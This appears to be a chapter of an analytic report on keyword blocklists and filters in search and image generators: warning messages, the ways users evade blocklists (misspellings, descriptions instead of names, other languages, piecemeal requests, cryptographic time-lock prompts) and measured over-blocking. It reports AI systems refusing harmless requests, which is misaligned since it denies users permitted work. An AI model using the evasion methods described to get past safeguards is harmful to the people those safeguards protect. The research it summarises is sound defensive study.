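| 2023 | Warning only, chatbot switched off | 0.088% |

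The share rose again without the chatbot, as expected if the chatbot had been helping. But the rise reversed only about a third of the earlier fall, so either the chatbot had a lasting effect or something else caused most of the decline. Aylo had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before July 2023.

Few people accepted the offer of help. Users asked the chatbot for more information 1,656 times and clicked through to Stop It Now 490 times, less than once for every 4,000 times the chatbot appeared. The helpline identified 68 calls and chats that the project had probably prompted. Some callers wanted to change their behaviour, while others were terrified of arrest or wanted the warning removed from their screen. Advertising the support service this way is cheap, so even a few hundred contacts may be worthwhile, but the rate of requests fell over time.

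### Does the wording of a warning matter?

Google shows a warning box for searches that seem to seek abuse material. It detects these searches mostly with classifiers, supplemented by keyword lists. The box appeared for about 20 million queries a month in late 2024 and early 2025. Some of these were false positives, such as searches for news about a criminal case.

In February 2025, Google replaced a message that mostly explained how to report illegal material with one that stressed the consequences of searching for it and offered confidential help. Umbach and colleagues compared nearly 700,000 search sessions in nine countries that received the new message with about 370,000 in five countries that showed no message. They measured how often people made another such search in the same session, before and after the switch, and subtracted the change in the comparison countries to remove trends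 that affected both groups.

The new message reduced repeat searches by 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 5.0. People clicked a link to a support service in 0.73% of sessions. In the UK, where the old box already had such a link, the share of sessions with a click rose from 0.5% to 1.7% after the redesign.

The test compared one message with another, so it did not measure the effect of a warning compared with no warning. The researchers had only about three weeks of data from before the change, and a widely reported arrest in Denmark distorted the comparison for a couple of weeks. They also couldn't track people who left Google, so they couldn't distinguish someone who closed the page out of fear from someone who opened a dark web browser. Several of the researchers work for Google, and the company doesn't release the underlying records.

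### Who stops and who finds another word

The deterrence studies and the Instagram studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measured different things. Steel tracked a fixed set of terms, and Scanlan and colleagues counted searches that matched Aylo's list, so both methods would record one fewer search for abuse material if a user switched to an unlisted spelling. The Instagram researchers looked for those spellings but could not count the people who had stopped searching.

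Experiments with decoy websites avoid this problem, because a visitor's choice to leave can't be mistaken for a change of spelling. Umbach and colleagues describe several by Jeremy Prichard and others, who built sites that appeared to offer sexual material and randomly showed some visitors a warning. Men who saw a warning were less likely to continue. The samples were modest, and for ethical reasons the sites advertised "barely legal" pornography instead of abuse material. Together with the field studies, these experiments make it fairly likely that warnings stop some people.

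Blocked queries probably work best on people who are acting alone and have not yet made up their minds. Such a person may have typed the query on impulse, and would learn from a warning that the search is illegal and that someone may have noticed it. They would also have to find out for themselves which other words lead to the material.

When Instagram blocked a tag, users could learn an altered spelling from any post that used it, and the new tag became useful as soon as others adopted it. Using the tag was not a crime, and it brought attention and sympathy. Blocking the old tag therefore only slightly inconvenienced a group with strong reasons to stay in touch.

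This difference between eating disorders and child abuse is not absolute. Committed seekers of abuse material also use code words, and Steel found that about 20% of the most popular terms had changed between 2009 and 2014. Presumably some teenagers also looked up an eating-disorder tag once, saw that Instagram had blocked it and did something else.

Chancellor's team proposed that Instagram keep the tags searchable, show links to support organisations, and suggest recovery-related terms in the search box. People who want to talk about their illness would then have less reason to invent a tag that a support service can't follow. Google must keep abuse material out of its results, but it can still show links to news and educational pages below the warning and the offer of help. The page is then also useful to a student or a worried parent who typed the same words.

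## How easily blocklists are circumvented

People can get around a blocklist by rewording a request, because the list checks spelling while the model responds to meaning, and almost any meaning can be expressed in more ways than a list can hold. How often a list fails in practice depends on how plainly people ask and how much the model can infer from words not on the list.

### Ways around a list

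The simplest way around a blocklist is to alter the spelling of a listed word, for example with a typo or extra punctuation. Normalisation and fuzzy matching catch many of these changes but produce more false positives. Altering a name can also stop the model from recognising it. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, gave an image model the names of 50 film, cartoon and video game characters, and it drew about 30 of them recognisably. When they replaced one random letter in each name, it drew only eight, and when they replaced three, it drew one. Large language models usually handle typos much better, so a chatbot is probably more likely to recognise an altered name.

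An operator can add synonyms to a blocklist one by one, but descriptions are much harder to cover. A user can replace a person's name with details such as age, build and profession, and blocking those details would also block many harmless requests.

Users can get around a blocklist by switching to a language into which it hasn't been properly translated, which may be why Copilot answered so many election questions in German in 2024. Prompts can also get past a filter if understanding them requires knowledge of a particular culture. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) found that a prompt filter passed 98.9% of culture-specific prompts and 92.1% of a control set. After a second filter checked the images from five generators, an average of 96.3% of the culture-specific set and about 88% of the control set got through. The gap suggests a cultural blind spot, although the prompt filter also failed to block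 most of the control prompts.

Users can also request harmless parts separately and combine them. A filter that checks each request on its own finds nothing to block. The Brennan Center's testers did something similar when they used Gemini to finish Runway's picture.

### Midjourney after the block

Midjourney's election block of March 2024 allows a rough before-and-after comparison of the product. In February, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried 40 prompts on each of four image generators. Half were for pictures of Biden or Trump in compromising situations, and half for scenes of election fraud or voter intimidation. The testers tried each prompt as written and then had five attempts at rewording it. They recorded a failure if they got a picture that matched the prompt and that at least two of three researchers considered realistic and misleading.

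Midjourney failed 65% of the February tests about the candidates. After the block, it still failed 50%, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI election misinformation* (June 2024). Testers got around the block in some cases by adding a punctuation mark to a blocked prompt, and in others by describing the candidate's appearance instead of giving the name. Better normalisation would have dealt with the punctuation, but no rule for matching names can catch a description that doesn't include the name.

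The failure rate fell from 65% to 50%, so if the two tests were alike, the block prevented less than a quarter of the failures. Even that is uncertain, because with 20 prompts about the candidates, the difference is three prompts.

The June tests also covered four European politicians: Emmanuel Macron, Olaf Scholz, Donald Tusk and Ursula von der Leyen. Midjourney failed 40% of the tests overall, so it must have failed less often for these four than for Biden and Trump, the only two whose names it had announced it would block. This may be because the model had learned from far more pictures of the two Americans and could produce a good likeness from a description. If so, the most famous people would be the hardest to protect with a name blocklist.

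ChatGPT failed only 3.3% of the June tests. OpenAI used blocklists too, but ChatGPT's refusals, prompt rewriting and image classifiers probably account for most of the difference in failure rates.

ChatGPT's advantage was much smaller when there was no name to detect. In February, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every picture of the candidates, but ChatGPT failed 55% of the tests about voting and Image Creator failed 75%. Across all four generators, the failure rate was 59% for voting scenes and about 24% for candidates. A politician's name is an obvious term to block, but people can describe a scene at a polling station entirely in ordinary words.

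These failure rates come from tests in which people spent a day learning how to get past the safeguards and then tried to do it. Greene and colleagues caution that such tests may not reflect how people use image generators. The rates are weak evidence of what share of ordinary users would try to get past the safeguards, or would succeed.

### Characters drawn without their names

In the most detailed study of prompts that leave out a character's name, He and colleagues showed that users can also generate a protected character by accident. The study covered 50 characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Mario and Pikachu. It tested five image generators and one video generator, with most of the analysis done on Playground v2.5, an open image model.

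The counts come from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, which checked whether each picture contained a copyrighted character. On a sample of 200 pictures, its answer matched the majority view of six human judges 82.5% of the time, so the counts are approximate but good enough to reveal large differences. They measure how often a character is recognisable, which is not enough on its own for a court to find infringement.

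Playground drew about 60% of the characters when the prompt named them. It still drew about 48% when the prompt instead contained a language model's description of the character's appearance, which was around 60 words long and left out the name. Removing the name therefore reduced the number of characters it drew by only about a fifth.

Much shorter prompts worked nearly as well. For each character, the researchers collected 50 candidate keywords and ranked them in several ways. The most effective ranking was by how often a word appeared with the character's name in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images that developers use to train image generators. The top five words did almost as well as the 60-word description, and the top 20 did better. For one famous video game character, two generic words were enough.

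The success of this ranking helps explain why blocking a character's name doesn't reliably block the character. If captions often mention a character together with certain ordinary words, a model trained on them learns to associate those words with the character. A user who types the words may then get the character without intending to. It would be impractical for the operator to block the words, because most of them are useful in prompts for thousands of other pictures.

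DALL·E 3 blocked requests that named the characters, but the researchers got it to draw several of them from descriptions. They showed examples but didn't measure how often this worked, so this part of the study proves only that descriptions could get past the block. The video generator also drew characters from keywords alone.

### Rewriting and negative prompts

He and colleagues then tested two ways to prevent such pictures without retraining the model. In one, prompt rewriting, they told a language model to replace a copyrighted character in the prompt with a different one, using instructions closely based on what appeared to be OpenAI's own for DALL·E 3.

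The other was a negative prompt, a text describing what the picture should not contain. At each step, a diffusion model normally makes one estimate of the noise using the prompt and another using an empty text, then exaggerates the difference between them. A negative prompt replaces the empty text, so the picture moves towards the meaning of the prompt and away from that of the negative prompt.

The table shows how many of the 50 characters Playground drew, averaged over three runs.

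| Negative prompt | Prompt with the name | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten related keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting prompts, with no other defence, stopped about half of the successful attempts to generate a character. The rewritten prompts no longer contained the character's name but often kept recognisable features, such as Mario's moustache and clothes. Rewrites that failed to stop the character from appearing contained an average of 0.67 of the top five LAION keywords, compared with 0.39 for those that worked. A rewriter that only removes names therefore has much the same weakness as a name blocklist.

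Negative prompts did little while the name was still in the main prompt, because the two prompts conflicted. Using negative prompts and also removing the name worked much better, reducing the number of characters generated from about 30 to about four. This combination also worked on three other open image models, where between two and five characters remained. On the video generator, the count fell only from 28 to 11.

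Users still got roughly what they had requested. The researchers had another model score how well each picture showed the character's general type, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey Mouse. The score rose slightly, from 0.75 without safeguards to 0.81 with the combined safeguards, probably because the rewritten prompts contained more detail. For comparison, pictures generated from names with three wrong letters scored 0.33.

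A character's name was more useful in the negative prompt than it would have been on a blocklist. The model responds to the meaning of a name in the negative prompt, so the name also counteracts prompts that never mention it. When the prompts were 60-word descriptions, adding the name as a negative prompt cut the number of characters generated from 21 to about 10.

To do this, however, the system has to know which character to exclude, and the main experiments assumed that it did. In a separate test, a language model recognised 93.7% of 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters and wrongly flagged 3.3% of ordinary prompts, so the assumption is reasonable for famous characters. It would be harder to meet for obscure ones, which the main study did not test, since all 50 of its characters were popular.

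### A keyword list that did well

One large test found blocklists useful against requests that people hadn't disguised, though the other evidence so far makes them look close to useless. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,432 prompts that reliably produce risky images, in 14 categories including explicit pornography, bloody scenes, drug crimes, company logos and political figures.

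The researchers tested several filters with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open image model. They generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if their detector flagged at least one as risky. The risk ratio is the share of prompts that succeed, so a lower ratio means a better filter.

Without a filter, the average risk ratio was 0.790. A keyword blocklist cut it to 0.119 and a text classifier to 0.170, while two image filters cut it only to 0.662 and 0.510. All four together cut it to 0.089, not much lower than the blocklist alone did.

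The 0.170 figure for the text classifier looks like a mistake. It is the classifier's ratio for the last category, political metaphor, while its ratios for all 14 categories average 0.247. Correcting this would increase the blocklist's lead.

But the comparison strongly favoured the blocklist, because Zhang and colleagues built it from the test prompts themselves. They had GPT-4o extract keywords from every prompt and, for most categories, listed about 20 of the most frequent. For political figures, logos and cartoon characters, they listed every name that appeared in the prompts. These names made up 840 of the list's roughly 1,080 entries. The researchers made their own list because existing ones didn't cover the benchmark's range of risks, so a company using a ready-made list should expect worse results.

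Logos and cartoon characters account for about two thirds of the blocklist's lead over the text classifier in the corrected average. The classifier was not designed to detect copyright problems, and the blocklist contained all the relevant names. The classifier was slightly better on explicit pornography and political metaphor, and clearly better on weapons and conflict.

The paper reports that the list matched 99.8% of the prompts about political figures, yet it gives a risk ratio of 0.178 for that category with the same filter. These numbers are also hard to reconcile, because if the filter had blocked nearly all of those prompts, hardly any could have produced an image. The 0.119 is therefore best treated as approximate.

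More seriously, Zhang and colleagues tested the filters only on risky prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored zero, the best possible result. The list includes "store", "bag", "power", "smoke" and "ants", so it would block many innocent requests, but nobody can calculate its precision because the test included no harmless prompts. The researchers did use 3,000 ordinary prompts elsewhere in the study, to check whether changes to the model itself had made its pictures worse.

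Researchers also tested the filters on 700 of the risky prompts, reworded by five automated methods to get past filters. Some methods replaced risky words with invented strings that the image model still associates with the same things. Others used a language model to find substitutes or write indirect descriptions.

| Filter | 700 prompts, unaltered | Same prompts, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword blocklist | 0.02 | 0.10 to 0.64 |
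| Text classifier | 0.19 | 0.23 to 0.52 |
| Image filter for sexual content | 0.67 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| General image filter | 0.47 | 0.53 to 0.58 |
| All four together | 0.00 | 0.03 to 0.25 |

The blocklist stopped nearly all of the original prompts but let through as many as 64% of the altered ones. The 64% came from a method that used invented strings. The text classifier caught most of those prompts because it compares meaning instead of spelling. Against each of the other four methods, the blocklist let through fewer prompts than the classifier did. Combining filters worked better than using the best single filter, because a prompt then had to get past both the word list and the checks on meaning.

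These results fit with those of He and colleagues. The original benchmark prompts usually name the content to be generated, and the researchers had polished them to make the risky meaning clear, so a list that contains the right words will block them. He and colleagues removed the names, and the model still produced the character from the rest of the prompt.

Describing something instead of using its blocked name may work better with more capable image models. Zhang and colleagues tested eight generators without filters, and the more capable ones tended to have higher risk ratios, reaching 0.923 for Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers suggest that these models follow complicated instructions better. If so, a user who avoids a listed word loses less of the intended picture with a more capable model.

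### Limits in theory

Some computer scientists have tried to prove that filters must fail however well companies design them. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, which concern the text itself, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning. A ban on listed words is syntactic, and software can always check it. But companies usually want to enforce semantic rules, such as a ban on giving instructions for a crime.

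Glukhov and colleagues first argue from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A filter therefore can't identify every malicious program that a user submits or a model writes. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as the researchers acknowledge. It also rules out only a filter that is right in every case, and antivirus software is useful despite the same limit.

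The second argument covers texts of limited length, so it is closer to real products. It assumes that a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user specifies, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden in code if the user can decode it. If a filter permits some texts and forbids others, then for any permitted text there is a code that turns a forbidden text into it. The filter checks only the output, not which codes the user can decode, so it can't rule out that the permitted text is a forbidden one in code. It would have to forbid that text too, and every other text for the same reason, so the only consistent policies are to permit everything or nothing.

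The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are strong assumptions. A company would not normally forbid a recipe just because it could be a coded message. A filter that also reads the prompt may detect the user's instructions for the code, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result does not cover such filters. The argument also assumes that the model can use the code reliably. Models in 2023 often made mistakes with complicated codes, but today's models are much more capable, so this assumption has become more realistic.

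Glukhov and colleagues extend the argument to mosaic prompts, in which a user requests harmless parts separately and combines them into a forbidden text. Their argument also covers syntactic rules, including blocklists. Even if a filter permitted only two different answers, a user could let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and extract a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 requests, which a company could easily notice. More realistic versions need fewer requests, but the user has to know what the parts are and how they fit together, and someone who knows that may not need the model's help.

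In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that run much faster than the model and can't inspect its internal workings. They use cryptography to prove that for some models, no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In a tiny example, the puzzle is to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 33 each time. A solver has to do the squarings one after another and ends up with 16. The puzzle's creator knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The creator therefore only needs 2 to the power 4, which is also 16. With enormous prime numbers and many more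 squarings, the shortcut is still quick, but solving the puzzle without it takes a long time.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to such a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely words, so the attacker uses these digits instead and generates a prompt that reads like an innocent one. The target model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

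Ball and colleagues also prove limits for filters that check outputs and for filters that edit prompts, including by rewriting them. If a hidden signal can survive a certain kind of edit, then for some models, a filter that makes only that kind of edit can't stop every harmful request.

All these theorems depend on standard but unproved assumptions in cryptography, and they show only that filters cannot protect some models. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in the main proof, which has to decode hidden messages and obey them, is contrived. But they note that apparently artificial weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of over $60 million from an application on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. That is a fair reason not to promise complete security, particularly if a company doesn't trust its own model.

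The theorems matter less for everyday misuse. They include no estimate of how many people get past a filter, and people can avoid a blocklisted word without cryptography. The theorems also don't show that a filter is useless against someone who asks plainly, gives up after a refusal or gets a protected character by accident. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with measures such as limiting what untrusted users can access and monitoring their behaviour. A company that monitors users can act on a suspicious series of requests even if its filter passed each one.

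## How much legitimate use blocklists stop

Tests of circumvention measure how many harmful requests get past a filter, but filters also block harmless ones. Because most requests are harmless, even a small error rate can block more harmless requests than there are harmful requests to catch.

### Why rare harm makes a list look worse

Suppose an image generator receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 0.5% are harmful. Its blocklist blocks 60% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones. That is 3,000 of the 5,000 harmful prompts and 9,950 of the 995,000 harmless ones. Only 3,000 of the 12,950 blocked prompts were harmful, a precision of about 23%.

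By other measures the list looks excellent. It leaves 99% of harmless prompts alone and makes the right decision on 98.8% of all prompts. (An empty list would be right on 99.5% of them, so that second measure isn't worth much.)

Precision is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of prompts that are harmful (the base rate), *r* is the share of harmful prompts that the list catches, and *f* is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks. In the table, *r* is 60%, *f* is 1%, and only the base rate changes.

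| Harmful share of 1,000,000 prompts | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300,000 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 60,000 | 9,000 | 87% |
| 1% | 6,000 | 9,900 | 38% |
| 0.5% | 3,000 | 9,950 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 600 | 9,990 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 60 | 9,999 | 0.6% |

Every row uses the same list. As harmful prompts become rarer, correct blocks fall in proportion, while wrong blocks level off at about 10,000. When less than about 1.6% of prompts are harmful, most blocks are wrong. A developer who tests the list on a set of prompts that is half harmful would measure a precision of 98%, but could find it much lower after launch.

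Catching more harmful prompts does little to improve precision. The list that Zhang and colleagues built from their own test prompts cut the risk ratio by about 85%. If the list in the example caught 85% of harmful prompts rather than 60%, its precision would rise only from 23% to 30%. Cutting false matches from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 75%. Adding entries usually increases false matches. An ordinary word that appears in one of every 1,000 harmless prompts can add as much as 0.1 percentage points to the false positive rate, so ten such words can bring it to 1%.

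The assumed 1% is not unreasonably high. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested HERALD, a trained classifier for harmful prompts, on seven sets of harmless prompts. On average, it wrongly flagged 1.1% to 1.4% of them, depending on the language model it worked with. It made no mistakes on programming and school mathematics but flagged roughly 3% to 6% of a set of general instructions, which are probably closer to what people type into a chatbot.

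Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that users of DALL·E 2, its earlier image generator, downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. Confirmed violations therefore made up less than 0.015% of all downloaded or shared images, and false alarms less than 0.035%. A precision of 30% is high when violations are that rare. At the same base rate, the list in the example would have a precision below 1%.

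These figures come from a small group of trusted users, and a text filter had already rejected some of their prompts. The base rate is probably higher for a product open to everyone, but companies rarely disclose it.

### Why harmless requests match

Many false positives come from words that also have innocent uses. In early 2023 Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, asked Midjourney for a fun picture of a placenta to give to a friend who studies the organ. Midjourney rejected the prompt. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* lists other blocked terms, including "fallopian tubes", "mammary glands", "sperm", "cervix" and "vulva". Holz, Midjourney's founder, called the ban a temporary measure against violent and sexual pictures while the company "improves things on the AI side".

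By 2023, Midjourney's blocklist had grown, or more of it had become known. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) reported that Midjourney blocked "abortion", "condom", "IUD" and "speculum" (an instrument for gynaecological examinations), but allowed "stethoscope", "liver" and "kidney". The error message for "abortion" named the banned word, which confirms that a keyword blocklist was responsible.

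Midjourney's model produced sexual or gory pictures from some medical language, and the ban did not fix this. When Rockwell tried the British spelling of a blocked medical phrase, she got pictures of nudity and injuries unrelated to medical treatment. Bill Howe, a researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that companies "lock down the prompts" because it is the cheapest and quickest response, and that doing so produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". Holz said he was testing a replacement that would not rely on banned words. But when Riccio, Curto and Oliver audited Midjourney in 2024, it still rejected prompts about menstruation and giving birth. Either old blocklist entries or a newer classifier could have been the cause.

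Name blocklists also cause a different kind of mistake by blocking the names of people who need no protection. In September 2023, Bing Image Creator refused every prompt containing "Julius Caesar" or "Marcus Aurelius", including one for Caesar petting a cat. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reports that "Caesar" or "Aurelius" alone produced moody pictures of Roman leaders. Bing also accepted Nero, Caligula and Commodus, whose reigns were more violent than Marcus Aurelius's.

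Bing treated the full names and the single words differently even though they mean practically the same thing, which strongly suggests string matching. That does not explain how the two Romans got onto a list. 404 Media suggested that a flood of requests might have triggered an abuse detector, since jokes about how often men think about the Roman Empire were popular that month. Bing blocked Hitler and Stalin but allowed Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler, so whoever chose the names did not simply go by cruelty.

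Some blocks are harder to classify as errors. In *Why is "Hermione Granger" being blocked?* (2024), an anonymous user of Microsoft's support forum complained that a prompt with the *Harry Potter* character had worked the night before. By April, other users could no longer generate Severus Snape or the actors who had played the characters. These blocks are false positives for someone making fan art, but Microsoft may have wanted to avoid copyright claims, in which case the list was working as intended. Blocking ordinary people who share a listed name, such as the hypothetical pupil called David Mayer, is more clearly an error.

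### Words that describe a group

A list can also affect one group of people far more than others if it contains words they use about themselves. The best measurement of this comes from training data. Developers of language models often start with a huge collection of web pages and delete the ones they don't want. For C4, a collection used to train the language model T5, its developers deleted every page containing any word on a public list of obscene and offensive terms. That list was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

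For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 without its blocklist filter to see what the filter had removed. It had reduced the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of under 8%. Measured in words and punctuation marks, the loss was 21%, because the deleted documents were on average about three times as long as the rest. Longer texts are more likely to contain a listed word, so the filter can delete a whole book chapter because of one rude quotation.

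The researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The list clearly removed a great deal besides pornography, though some of the other 69% of documents could have been hateful or obscene, and not deleted by mistake.

The blocklist was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list was therefore right about most of the pages in the sample, but losing the others matters more than precision to someone who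 wants a language model to know about gay people's lives.

The differences between dialects were much larger. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect of English with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations.

| Most likely variety of English | Share of documents the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
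| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

After the deletions, African American English made up only 0.07% of C4. The researchers point out that some words on the list are much less offensive when members of a group use them among themselves, and one entry was a reclaimed slur. The result may be partly circular, since a model that learned dialects from tweets could treat the listed words as evidence of African American English, but this effect would have to be large to produce a sevenfold difference.

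The researchers recommend against using blocklists to build datasets like C4, and expect models trained on C4 to work worse for the groups whose writing is missing. Unlike a blocked prompt, deleted training data produces no error message. But the matching rule is the same, so a chatbot that applied this list to its users' messages would probably interrupt some groups far more often than others.

### Measuring image generators from outside

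Riccio and colleagues found moderation in 24.17% of 805 attempts in their 2024 audit. They chose their 161 prompts to cover subjects that carry social stigma, such as illness, poverty, reproduction and nudity in art. Most prompts asked for a realistic portrait of a person. Every prompt returned thousands of pictures on Google's image search, so people could easily find the material that the generators would not produce.

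The results often had little to do with danger. The same four of the five generators rejected requests for a breastfeeding baby and a pole dancer. None of them blocked requests for an assassin, a smuggler or a mafia boss. Four also refused to show a person with anorexia. DALL·E 3, on Bing, returned a black screen for an environmentalist president but produced an image of a communist dictator. It moderated 83% of the prompts about artistic nudity in some way.

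The 24.17% is not a false positive rate, because a company might reasonably decline some of the prompts, such as one for a portrait of a Nazi official, and because stigmatised subjects make up a small part of what people request. Three of the five generators also came from Stability AI, so the audit compared fewer moderation policies than it seems to.

The audit also cannot always show which mechanism blocked a request. The blanket rejection of the word "nude" points to a keyword blocklist, but many of the other refusals could have come from a classifier. The stage at which the block happened sometimes helps to identify the mechanism. Two of Stability AI's models accepted a request for "an obese person", made the picture and then withheld it as unsafe, so that decision must have come from a check on the image, not from a blocklist.

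*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more systematic test, with 4,600 harmless image prompts that sound risky. The researchers took most of their ideas from harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse, and had a language model turn these into requests for pictures. The same model then removed prompts that had become harmful. People who checked samples of the remaining prompts agreed that more than 92% in each category were harmless. The researchers then sent each prompt eight times to another model, Chameleon-7B, and kept the ones it refused often. They also made harmful versions of a smaller set, to measure how often models accept harmful prompts as well as how often they refuse harmless ones.

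| Image generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| DALL·E 3 (for developers) | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| DALL·E 3 (in ChatGPT) | 51.7% | 76.3% |

Generators that responded more safely to harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean identical rankings). But the version of DALL·E 3 for developers refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than either Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro. Cheng and colleagues credit its language-model text filter, and suspect that ChatGPT applied a stricter policy because it served the general public.

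Two systems refused harmless prompts about illegal activities more often than harmful ones. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%, respectively. In one pair, the refused prompt asked for a video game scene about planning drug smuggling, and the accepted prompt asked for a scene of real smugglers planning it. Both used the same words for the drug and the smuggling, so a simple keyword blocklist would have treated them alike. Whatever the cause, classifiers and learned refusals can evidently overreact to harmless contexts too.

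Rewriting the prompts got many more of them accepted. In the illegal activities category, ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%. But people who compared the rewritten prompts with the originals found that only 44% in that category kept their meaning, so users often got a picture of something they hadn't asked for.

The researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble, so ChatGPT's 51.7% does not measure how often it refused ordinary requests. They also set FLUX1.1 Pro to its strictest level. The benchmark is useful for comparing systems and for finding the subjects where a filter blocks too much.

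### What is known about newer systems

All the generators in the *OVERT* test now have successors, and the more recent evidence is patchy. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sent 5,493 requests to each of several image generators to study stereotypes. The requests described mild scenes, such as a person sprinting on a running track, and left out the attribute being studied, such as the runner's race. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of requests. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2%, mostly in the categories of race, religion and profession. Filters, learned refusals and technical errors could all have contributed. Still, a seventyfold difference on identical prompts suggests that a generator built with today's technology doesn't have to turn down one request in five.

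Isolated mistaken refusals also still occur. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, classed four harmless creative prompts as prohibited cyber content, and did so again on several retries. Some refusals in the benchmark stopped when the researchers repeated the prompt or explained that the content was fictional. These examples are too few to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

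OpenAI could publish the share of harmless requests that its safeguards block, but its newest reports on image generators omit it. In 2025 it published wrongful refusals alongside unsafe results. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports only how many prohibited pictures the safeguards caught, using prompts that OpenAI designed to produce them. The later report on Images 2.5 does the same, and finds that about 1% of such prompts still led to a prohibited picture. A company that reports only what its safeguards miss can improve its published figures by blocking more requests, including harmless ones.

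### When many false positives are a fair price

Companies usually defend over-blocking as caution. When 404 Media asked about the Roman names, Microsoft replied that its tool "may block prompts that could be harmful even if not perceived that way". OpenAI told users in *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?* that it had built its filter "to err on the side of caution" and that the filter would occasionally flag innocent prompts.

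There is a good argument for tolerating some wrongful blocks, because the two kinds of error can do very different amounts of harm. A wrongly blocked picture may waste a minute of someone's time, whereas a sexual image of a child does lasting damage. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* accordingly describes especially strict thresholds for videos involving minors. A bioweapons expert found that in a few cases, pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0 were accurate enough that they might help a novice make something dangerous. OpenAI therefore checks all of that generator's inputs and outputs against a special policy on biological risks. It kept this check for Images 2.5, although its own tests put the newer model below the danger threshold.

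In the opening calculation, the list wrongly blocks about 3.3 prompts for each harmful one it stops when 0.5% of prompts are harmful, and about 167 when 0.01% are. Most people would probably accept 167 brief interruptions to prevent one sexual image of a child, but few would accept even three to prevent a joke picture of a celebrity.

But blocking a prompt does not always prevent the harm. If half the people with harmful prompts reword them and succeed, the number of wrong blocks for each harmful picture prevented doubles. It rises further if another safeguard would have caught the picture anyway. In a test of Images 2.0 in its standard mode, OpenAI's image check caught 598 of 685 prohibited pictures. The prompt check would have caught 529 of the 685, but the image check missed only 60 of those 529. If the blocklist in the example overlapped with an image check to the same extent, only about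 340 of its 3,000 correct blocks would stop a picture that the image check would miss, with about 29 wrong blocks for each. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's prompt check was a classifier, but it suggests that a blocklist is most useful in a product with no reliable image check.

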